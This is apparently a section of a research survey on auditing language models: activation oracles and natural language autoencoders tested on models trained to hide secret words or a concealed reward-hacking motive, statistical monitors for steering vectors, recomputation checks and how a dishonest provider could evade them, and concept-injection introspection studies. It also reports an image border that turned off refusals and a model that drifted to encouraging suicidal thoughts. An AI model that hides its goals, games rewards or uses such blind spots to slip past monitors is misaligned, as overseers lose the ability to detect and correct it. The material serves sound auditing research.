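An investigator can ask an oracle, for example, whether the model is keeping a secret. Training an oracle requires examples with known answers, while training an autoencoder requires only activations after the first stage. But oracles take much less compute to train. The one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used about 580 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half) for the main training stage of an autoencoder for the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

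The question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by up to 10%. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Karvonen and colleagues likewise report that their oracles often give answers with little basis. An unprompted mention of Russian in an autoencoder's description is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user is Russian.

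### Results in audits

Both groups tested their tools on models that researchers had built to conceal information. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle scored 59% on this test, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

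Simple methods that don't look inside the model are harder to beat. The best of these was to prefill the start of a user message, such as "The secret is", and let the model complete it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks but did worse on the third. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting was good at detecting hallucinations, so an oracle may add little there.

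The autoencoder's test was harder because the auditor had to find a motive, not just a word. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws and hide this. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the model knew the flaws had been documented.

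Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in most attempts. When the auditor could search the early training data that contained the fictitious documents, it did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder didn't help. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found.

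The test also gave the autoencoder some help. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for the flaws. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor who didn't know which layer to use might have missed the motive. The researchers also expanded an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model. This seems fair, since such evidence can be sound, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier audits.

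Both tools can also describe how activations differ between two versions of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found this for autoencoders in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. A later section covers this use.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. The one for the carrot couplet, for example, quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in their descriptions. But a second language model, given only the descriptions, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. In one example, the text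 gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name came next, but it gave "Kristopher Ellis" and other invented names.

These percentages overstate the problem for someone investigating a model's internal state, because a correct description of something the model had inferred would also count as unsupported. That includes the early mentions of Russian, which were the most useful part of those descriptions.

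Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend focusing on themes rather than details and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. In their tests, thematic claims and recurring claims were more often true. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved.

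In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this problem comes from the training objective. Accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true. If the verbalizer names a particular Korean king whenever a text is about that king's dynasty, the reconstructor can learn what the name stands for and rebuild the activation well, even if the text never mentions the king. The deletion experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fit this argument. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to verify individual claims.

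### Predicting what the model would have done

Ideally, a description would help predict how the answer would have changed if the evidence had been different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this by having a language model read a transcript and estimate the probability that a claim about the target model's behavior under changed conditions is true. In some runs, the language model can also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that several of these tools, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

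Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test with hints. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model chose the wrong option, they checked whether it would have answered correctly without the mark. They then asked another model to predict the result from a description of the activation at the last mark. The predictions improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor changes to the method improved them further. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, descriptions can help researchers choose which evidence to change, but researchers still need to change it and check whether the answer changes.

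Descriptions may be better at showing what the model represents as it writes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it made up the missing information without saying so. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-positive rate on transcripts without inventions was about 1%. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

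In a final stage of training, the researchers rewarded claims that a judge could verify from the text and penalized false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the model. This may be because the text gives no reason to mention an injected concept, so naming it resembles the kind of error that the training penalizes. The choice of layer also affects how reliably the descriptions identify an injected concept. An autoencoder trained on layer 24 described a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably when applied to layer 12 or 18 than when applied to layer 24.

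Running an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it can write about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need roughly 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by describing the average activation of neighboring tokens instead of each one. Averaging made invented information easier to detect until the averaged stretch became longer than the invented passage. It also made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mostly in the description of a single token, at the start of the model's reply.

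## Detecting an added vector from outside the model

An investigator who suspects a particular steering vector can check whether the activations have shifted in that vector's direction, which is quicker than getting a description of the activations in words. A monitor, a program that reads the activations from outside the model, can do this with simple arithmetic at each token. The hard part is distinguishing the shift from normal variation between prompts.

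### The matched filter

Engineers use a matched filter to find a signal of known shape in noise. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) applies this filter to steering vectors, mainly to explain why a model could learn to detect one itself, which a later section covers. The same mathematics works for a monitor outside the model.

Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and token. Without steering, $h$ varies around an average $\mu$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this variation: its diagonal entries give the variance of each number in $h$, and its other entries show which numbers rise and fall together. Steering adds $\alpha v$, which moves the average but leaves the variation unchanged. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the monitor has to choose between two hypotheses:

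$$H_0: h \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma) \qquad H_1: h \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + \alpha v, \Sigma)$$

The log-likelihood ratio shows how strongly an observed $h$ favors steering:

$$\log \frac{p(h \mid H_1)}{p(h \mid H_0)} = \alpha\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu) - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best test at any given false-positive rate is to raise an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold. Only the first term depends on $h$, so the monitor needs to compute only

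$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

This subtracts the expected activations, gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and measures how much of the remainder lies along $v$.

Without steering, $s$ averages 0. With steering, it averages $\alpha\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$. Its variance is $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ in both cases. Dividing the shift in the average by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

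$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\alpha\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}} = \alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The detection rate is then $\Phi(\text{SNR} - 1.645)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

For example, if a model has only two activations, with variances 1 and 4, and a steering vector raises both equally, then $\Sigma = \text{diag}(1, 4)$, $v = (1, 1)$ and $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v = 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} = 1.25$. The last column of the table shows the results when the monitor projects $h - \mu$ onto $v$ without weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$.

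| Strength $\alpha$ | SNR | Detection with matched filter | Detection with plain projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 72% | 56% |
| 4 | 4.47 | 99.8% | 97% |

The detection rate rises steeply with steering strength, so a monitor that reliably detects heavy steering can still miss most cases of light steering. Averaging over tokens helps if the steering continues throughout a response. With $n$ independent tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so 16 tokens at $\alpha = 1$ would be as informative as one token at $\alpha = 4$. But neighboring tokens have correlated activations, so the real gain is smaller.

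Real activations don't follow a normal distribution exactly, and $\mu$ depends on the prompt. $\Sigma$ is also difficult to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a model with 4,096 activations per token. Many monitors therefore use the plain projection, which is the best choice only if activations vary equally in all directions.

### Why the direction matters

Suppose the monitor looks for a direction $u$ when the steering vector is $v$. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

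$$\text{SNR}_u = \rho\, \alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad \rho = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u)(v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v)}}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how well the two directions align after accounting for normal variation. In the example with $\alpha = 4$, watching only the second activation, $u = (0, 1)$, gives $\rho \approx 0.45$ and lowers detection from 99.8% to 64%. Watching $u = (1, -4)$ gives $\rho = 0$, so the monitor flags steered responses no more often than unsteered ones.

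A bad choice is much more likely in a real model, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, $\rho$ for a random direction is typically about 0.016. That would reduce a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.47 to about 0.07, and the detection rate would be roughly 5%, the same as the false-positive rate.

Measuring the overall distance between $h$ and $\mu$ doesn't require choosing a direction, but it adds up the normal variation in all 4,096 dimensions, which hides a shift in just one of them. At the same signal-to-noise ratio of 4.47, this test would detect only about 8% of cases.

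Checking a list of candidate directions is a better compromise. The monitor computes $s$ for each candidate and raises an alarm if any result exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to rise as the list grows, because each candidate adds another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 candidates, a threshold of 3.89 standard deviations keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. The score for a steering vector on the list with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.47 would still exceed that threshold about 72% of the time.

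### Persona vectors

One source of candidate directions is persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a named trait, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

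1. Write one set of prompts that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model respond to both.
3. Use a second language model to score each response for the trait and for coherence, and discard responses that don't fit.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses in each group.
5. Subtract one average from the other: $v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$.

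A monitor can then project new activations onto $v$ to estimate how strongly the trait is present. This works only for traits someone has named in advance. For example, vectors for evil, sycophancy and rudeness might not reveal a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge.

The best direction to monitor can also change during training, and an early direction can be a poor choice for monitoring even if it still steers the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these vectors could still steer the finished model. But the cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was about 0.3. If activations varied equally in all directions, monitoring an early direction would lower detection of a late vector from 99.8% to about 38% at the strength in the example above.

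### A test with image borders

In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) tested this type of monitoring on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. They put specially designed borders around ordinary photos, and each border shifted the model's activations much as a steering vector would, with no direct edits to them while the model ran. For example, one border gave the model an evil persona, and another made it refuse harmless questions.

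The cause is the border around the photo, which is part of the input but isn't evidence, since it has no bearing on whether an answer about the photo is right. It may be hard to tell such a border from a steering vector by looking only at the activations.

The monitor projected the activations at the last token of the prompt onto one direction. It raised an alarm if the result was outside the range for photos with ordinary borders, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers tried it on 96 new prompts.

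| Border | Direction monitored | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to shift a trait | The direction the border was designed to shift | 91–100% |
| Designed to shift a trait | Random (median of 100 directions) | 6–49% |
| Random noise of the same size | Any of the directions tested | At most 7% |

The low rate for noise shows that the monitor did not simply respond to unusual borders. The rates for random directions are often well above 5%, probably because the borders have strong effects in more than one direction. Even so, knowing the direction made a large difference, and here the researchers knew it in advance.

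Monitors for other personas often raised an alarm too, because the persona directions overlap (their cosine similarities were 0.12–0.48). For example, a border that makes the model evil could set off the sycophancy monitor. This overlap makes a short list of traits more useful for detecting that something is wrong, but less useful for identifying the problem.

To check that the directions caused the change in behavior, Bissenali and colleagues held the projection onto a direction at its normal value while the model read the input and replied. With the evil border, this lowered the share of misaligned replies from 66.6% to 4.9%. Doing the same with the refusal direction instead left the share at 62.5%. The monitor was therefore measuring something that affected the output.

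A monitor that looks only for values outside the normal range can miss a change that makes a suspicious request look ordinary. The refusal direction normally separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. A border that made the model comply with harmful requests reduced the AUROC to 0.55, close to guessing, by moving their activations into the range for harmless ones.

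A user without access to activations can crop the image slightly and ask again. In a test with the border for harmful compliance, the model's replies to harmful requests scored 0.57 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Small random crops lowered the score to 0.15 or less, close to the score of 0.07 with an ordinary border.

### Monitoring conversations and training

A model's traits can also shift without any tampering. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged each model's activations when it behaved as its usual assistant and subtracted the average for many other roles, such as a bard or a ghost. The resulting direction measures how close the model is to its usual persona.

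They then tracked this measure through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted further as the conversation continued and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

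In a separate test, the researchers assigned Qwen a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the usual assistant persona, the more often the model complied with the request. The correlation was 0.39–0.52, which is too weak to predict individual replies. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

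The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the models' position along this direction. A legitimate instruction can have the same kind of effect. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that scores on persona vectors rose steadily with the level of a trait the system prompt asked for. So a high score is evidence that a trait is active, but a user's request, a system prompt, an image border or a steering vector could have caused it. To find out which, an investigator has to compare the score with the one the visible input would normally produce.

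During training, the monitor compares the model's activations before and after an update. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the original work on persona vectors found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how much the model then showed the trait. The original work also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors so developers could flag a suspicious dataset before using it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extends this by tracking many traits at successive points in training. It targets emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

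### Recomputing a response

A matched filter has to allow for normal variation because the monitor doesn't know what the activations would have been without steering. Someone with a trusted copy of the weights can compute them by running the same prompt and response through it. Comparing the two sets of activations removes the variation between prompts, so the only remaining noise is small numerical differences between computers.

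If the numerical noise has a hundredth of the standard deviation of the normal variation, the signal-to-noise ratio in the example with $\alpha = 2$ rises from 2.24 to 224. The verifier can then detect the steering from the overall distance between the two sets of activations, even in 4,096 dimensions, without knowing the steering direction.

The numerical differences arise because computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the system is processing. Small differences can change a token and everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one Qwen3 model on the same input, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. A verifier therefore has to set a tolerance for these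 differences.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the company running the model records a fingerprint of the final layer's activations every 32 tokens. The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, in 258 bytes. A verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC rejects a response if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much.

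Across different graphics processors and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden system prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement produced at least 95 mismatches, one to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty at least 74, and a short one to praise tacos at least 67. The method therefore caught every added prompt, and it also caught every substituted model. This kind of check could have been useful in the Grok case, where xAI blamed a modified prompt. However, Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect.

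**Token-DiFR compares the text.** Models normally choose tokens with some randomness, but software generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, the verifier can reproduce the random number $g_i$ for each possible token $i$. If $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, the software chooses the token with the highest value of $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$. The verifier computes the gap between its own choice $\hat t$ and the token $t^*$ in the response:

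$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

If the tokens match, the gap is 0. Suppose a model is recommending a supplier, and the verifier calculates a score of 7.2 for one name and 4.1 for another. If the response contains the second name, the gap is 3.1, which rounding is unlikely to explain. If the scores were 7.20 and 7.19, rounding could explain the mismatch.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly when a company had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits per number. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. When the verifier used different hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one of the models.

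Activation-DiFR is a more sensitive version that compares fingerprints of activations. Both sides multiply their activation vectors by the same random matrix, which gives vectors with fewer entries while roughly preserving the distances between them. This method detected the compressed weights from just two tokens.

The main experiments in both studies tested changes to prompts, models, numerical precision or sampling, but not steering vectors. A vector that visibly changes a response should also change the recomputed activations or token choices, but these results don't show how weak a vector the methods would detect.

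### Evading recomputation

A dishonest company could steer a model, save the text, and then run that text through the unaltered model to produce the fingerprint. The fingerprint would match because it shows only that the text and the activations are consistent, not that the unaltered model generated the text. Token-DiFR would detect this, since the unaltered model with the agreed seed would have generated different tokens. Checking only responses at temperature zero, which need no seed, is less secure because a company could behave honestly at that setting and steer the model at others.

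Recomputation also requires the weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing parts of the model's computation inside secure hardware, so that a customer can check a model whose weights are secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) would have the company commit in advance to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling method, then prove that each response followed from them. Full cryptographic proofs are still slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one earlier system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model.

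If a company won't cooperate but the model's weights are public, a customer can compare many responses from the service with many from a trusted copy. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such test, using about ten responses per prompt, detected a range of alterations at a median rate of 77.4%. If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service's responses with its earlier ones, which would miss steering that was there from the start.

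Reducing the numerical noise would make all these comparisons stricter, and with no noise, even a tiny unexplained difference would be suspicious. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces activations exactly across several types of Nvidia processor by working out the order in which each type rounds numbers.

### Fixations in the trusted weights

Recomputation can show that a response came from particular weights and a particular prompt, but not that either is free of problems. OpenAI's goblins came from training, so a verifier who recomputed the response with the trained weights would get them again and find no difference, however strong the fixation. Recomputation would also miss the effect of the image borders, because the verifier's copy of the model would receive the same image and its activations would shift in the same way.

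Even an added vector can go undetected if someone builds it into the weights. Adding the same $\alpha v$ at every token is the same as adding a constant to one layer's output, which a developer can save in the model's weights. A verifier with the original weights would detect the change, but one who was given the altered version as the trusted copy would not.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* also applies recomputation to fine-tuning, which could reveal a training step the company did not disclose. But recomputation would not have flagged the goblins if OpenAI had trained the model exactly as planned, because the reward that produced them was part of that training.

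## Asking a model whether its activations were altered

Most of the checks in the previous section need something an ordinary user lacks, such as the activations, a trusted copy of the weights or the company's cooperation. Asking the model requires none of these. A steered model computes its reply from the altered activations, so the reply may contain information about the change, and the user doesn't have to guess the direction. To test whether models can report such changes, researchers have altered the activations themselves and then asked the model.

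### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1:

1. Prompt the model with "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at the last token before its reply. Do the same for many other words.
2. Subtract the average for the other words from the activations for "bread". The difference is a steering vector for bread.
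3. Explain to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before this question until the end of the reply.
5. Have a second model judge the reply.

The judge counts a response as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly. The report must come first because a steered model soon starts to write about the concept, and it could then infer the steering from its own text, as any reader of Golden Gate Claude's replies could.

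Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. A "yes" from these models was therefore good evidence of an injection, although zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Because the models missed most injections even at the best settings, a "no" was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected. Someone secretly steering a model would not choose the layer and strength to make detection easy, so the success rate could be lower in that case.

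The rate also depends on the vector and the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It did not detect random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it reported only 9 in 100. In another variant, Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, as a user with no particular suspicion probably would. The share of "yes" answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized what was happening.

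### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey calls a model's report introspective only if it meets four criteria. The first is accuracy, which means the report describes the model's internal state correctly. The second is grounding, which means the report would change if that state did, just as an answer grounded in evidence would change if the evidence did. If a model says it is a transformer because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded.

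The third criterion, internality, requires this dependence to run through the activations and not through text the model has already written. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state, not merely to put the state into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a feature for love and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because of how the question is worded, and the stimulated feature then makes "love" the next word. The sentence is accurate and grounded, but the model may not have represented anything about its own state until it wrote "love".

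Concept injection tests the first two criteria directly, because the experimenter knows which concept is active and can remove it. The rule about order addresses the third. Lindsey argues that a yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence for the fourth, but doesn't claim to demonstrate it. The argument is that a vector for bread would obviously make the model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes", so something in the model must first have detected that the activations were unusual. Most of the later dispute is about this inference.

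### Separating injected concepts from text

The vectors come from the activations a word produces in a prompt, so injecting one might only make the model process its input as if the word were there. To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's tokens. One version of the prompt asked the model to repeat the sentence, and another asked which word it was thinking about.

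All the models did well above chance at correctly reporting both the injected concept and the text, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So a model can report an injected concept and still correctly read the text at the same position. But removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse at the task, and Lindsey presents the result as proof that the ability exists, without claiming that it is general.

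### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that the word was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the vector for bread into the activations from before the prefilled word. The model tended to accept the word as intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the same vector after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier activations instead of judging from the text alone.

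Someone who can both prefill text and steer the model can therefore get it to vouch for the text, which makes tampering harder to detect. The effect was largest at a layer just past the middle of Opus 4.1, while the other two tests worked best about two-thirds of the way through, so the tests probably depend on different mechanisms. A model that reports accurately in one test may not do so in another.

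### A push towards "yes"

An added vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They injected concepts while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, the score for "NO" was 3.96 higher. The strongest injection at the first layer shifted the difference by 3.19 towards "YES", which counts as 97.3% accuracy on a measure that corrects for the model's initial preference for "NO".

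The same injection moved the scores by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. In this model, then, the apparent detection was only a general push towards "yes".

Lindsey had tested for a general push toward "yes" by injecting concepts during unrelated questions, and the share of "yes" answers did not rise. But counting answers can miss such a push when the model strongly favors "no". If the logit for "NO" starts 3.96 above the logit for "YES", a shift of 3.19 raises the probability of "YES" from 1.9% to 32%. If "NO" starts 10 ahead, as it might when the question is absurd, the same shift raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.1%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which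 makes the same comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, notes that a much larger model such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this bias.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking a question that has no "yes" option. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities fell to chance when the injection came after the first few layers. So the small model had usable information about the disturbance, even though its answer to the plain yes-or-no question was uninformative. Because the researchers told the model in the prompt that there had been an injection, these tests can't show whether it would report one when there was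 none.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the missing "none" option. Their prompt labels ten tokens, and the model has to name the altered one or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model can't infer the injection from its own text and no judge has to interpret the reply. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

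| Model | Named the right token after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random vectors of the same length left the models below chance at finding the token, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. Putting the concept words in the prompt without an injection didn't reproduce it either. Locating the token is better evidence than answering "yes", but it would be an unreliable way to detect injections. The models wrongly reported an injection in 11–37% of unaltered runs on average, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 87% of them when the labels were digits in shuffled order. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in a preliminary round, so the figures in the first column are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts.

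### Noticing a disturbance and guessing "apple"

A model might detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, after repeating Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Both models named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Neither reported an injection in the trials without one, although there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

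When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to choose common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, such as "cake" when the concept was "bread".

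Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct names to ordinary steering. The vector makes the model more likely to write the concept, so a model that has detected a disturbance and has to name it will sometimes name it correctly. Their other experiments fit this account. When they prefilled the model's earlier acknowledgment with the concept ("Bread." instead of "Ok."), the rate of correct names rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and the detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped steering before the reply began, correct names became much rarer. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, as one would expect if the vector took time to determine the guess.

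A model can also name a concept without having detected anything. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluator wrote the start of the reply, stating that the model had detected a thought about a certain word, and left the model to supply the next word. The models therefore never had to decide whether there had been an injection. The injected concept was the most likely next word in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron.

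Other evidence suggests that steering doesn't fully explain why models name the injected concept correctly. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, gave Gemma-3-27B the same injections with two different questions. When they asked for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the concept 3.3% of the time. When they asked about an injected thought, it reported one and gave the exact word 31.3% of the time. The question about thoughts may simply make it easier for the vector to influence the answer, but a nearly tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. In the Qwen experiment described below, the researchers removed the vector before they asked, and the model's activations still indicated which concept they had injected.

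Lederman and Mahowald also asked absurd questions as a comparison. At one of the better settings, the steered Qwen model reported the feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and 16% of its coherent replies agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as into itself. At the best layers, it reported its own injections more often than any of these things, so there seems to be a real effect on top of the bias. An auditor using such reports should ask similar comparison questions and give weight only to how much more often the model reports its own injections.

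### Altered activations or an odd prompt

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that every trial in the original design is either normal or steered, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that can detect only that something is unusual will therefore look as if it detects that its activations were altered.

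A third kind of trial doesn't alter the activations directly and uses only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with the concept and relates everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on normal and steered trials, but they often classified these new trials as injections too. Adding "the prompt was manipulated" to the list of possible answers did not solve the problem. Llama then performed near chance and favored the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

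This failure matters more to an investigator than the question of what counts as introspection. In the Grok case, xAI blamed a hidden change to the prompt, while in the Golden Gate case, Anthropic had altered the activations. The two cases need different remedies, and a model that reports an injection in both doesn't help the investigator choose between them. Its report could still be a useful first warning, since both kinds of tampering are worth finding.

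Singh and colleagues' deeper objection is that accuracy on any such test can't by itself establish that a model monitors its own states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passed some threshold might be very accurate, but nobody would say that it monitored its own thoughts. They conclude that researchers also need evidence from inside the model of a separate process that represents its states. They don't claim that the model lacks such a process.

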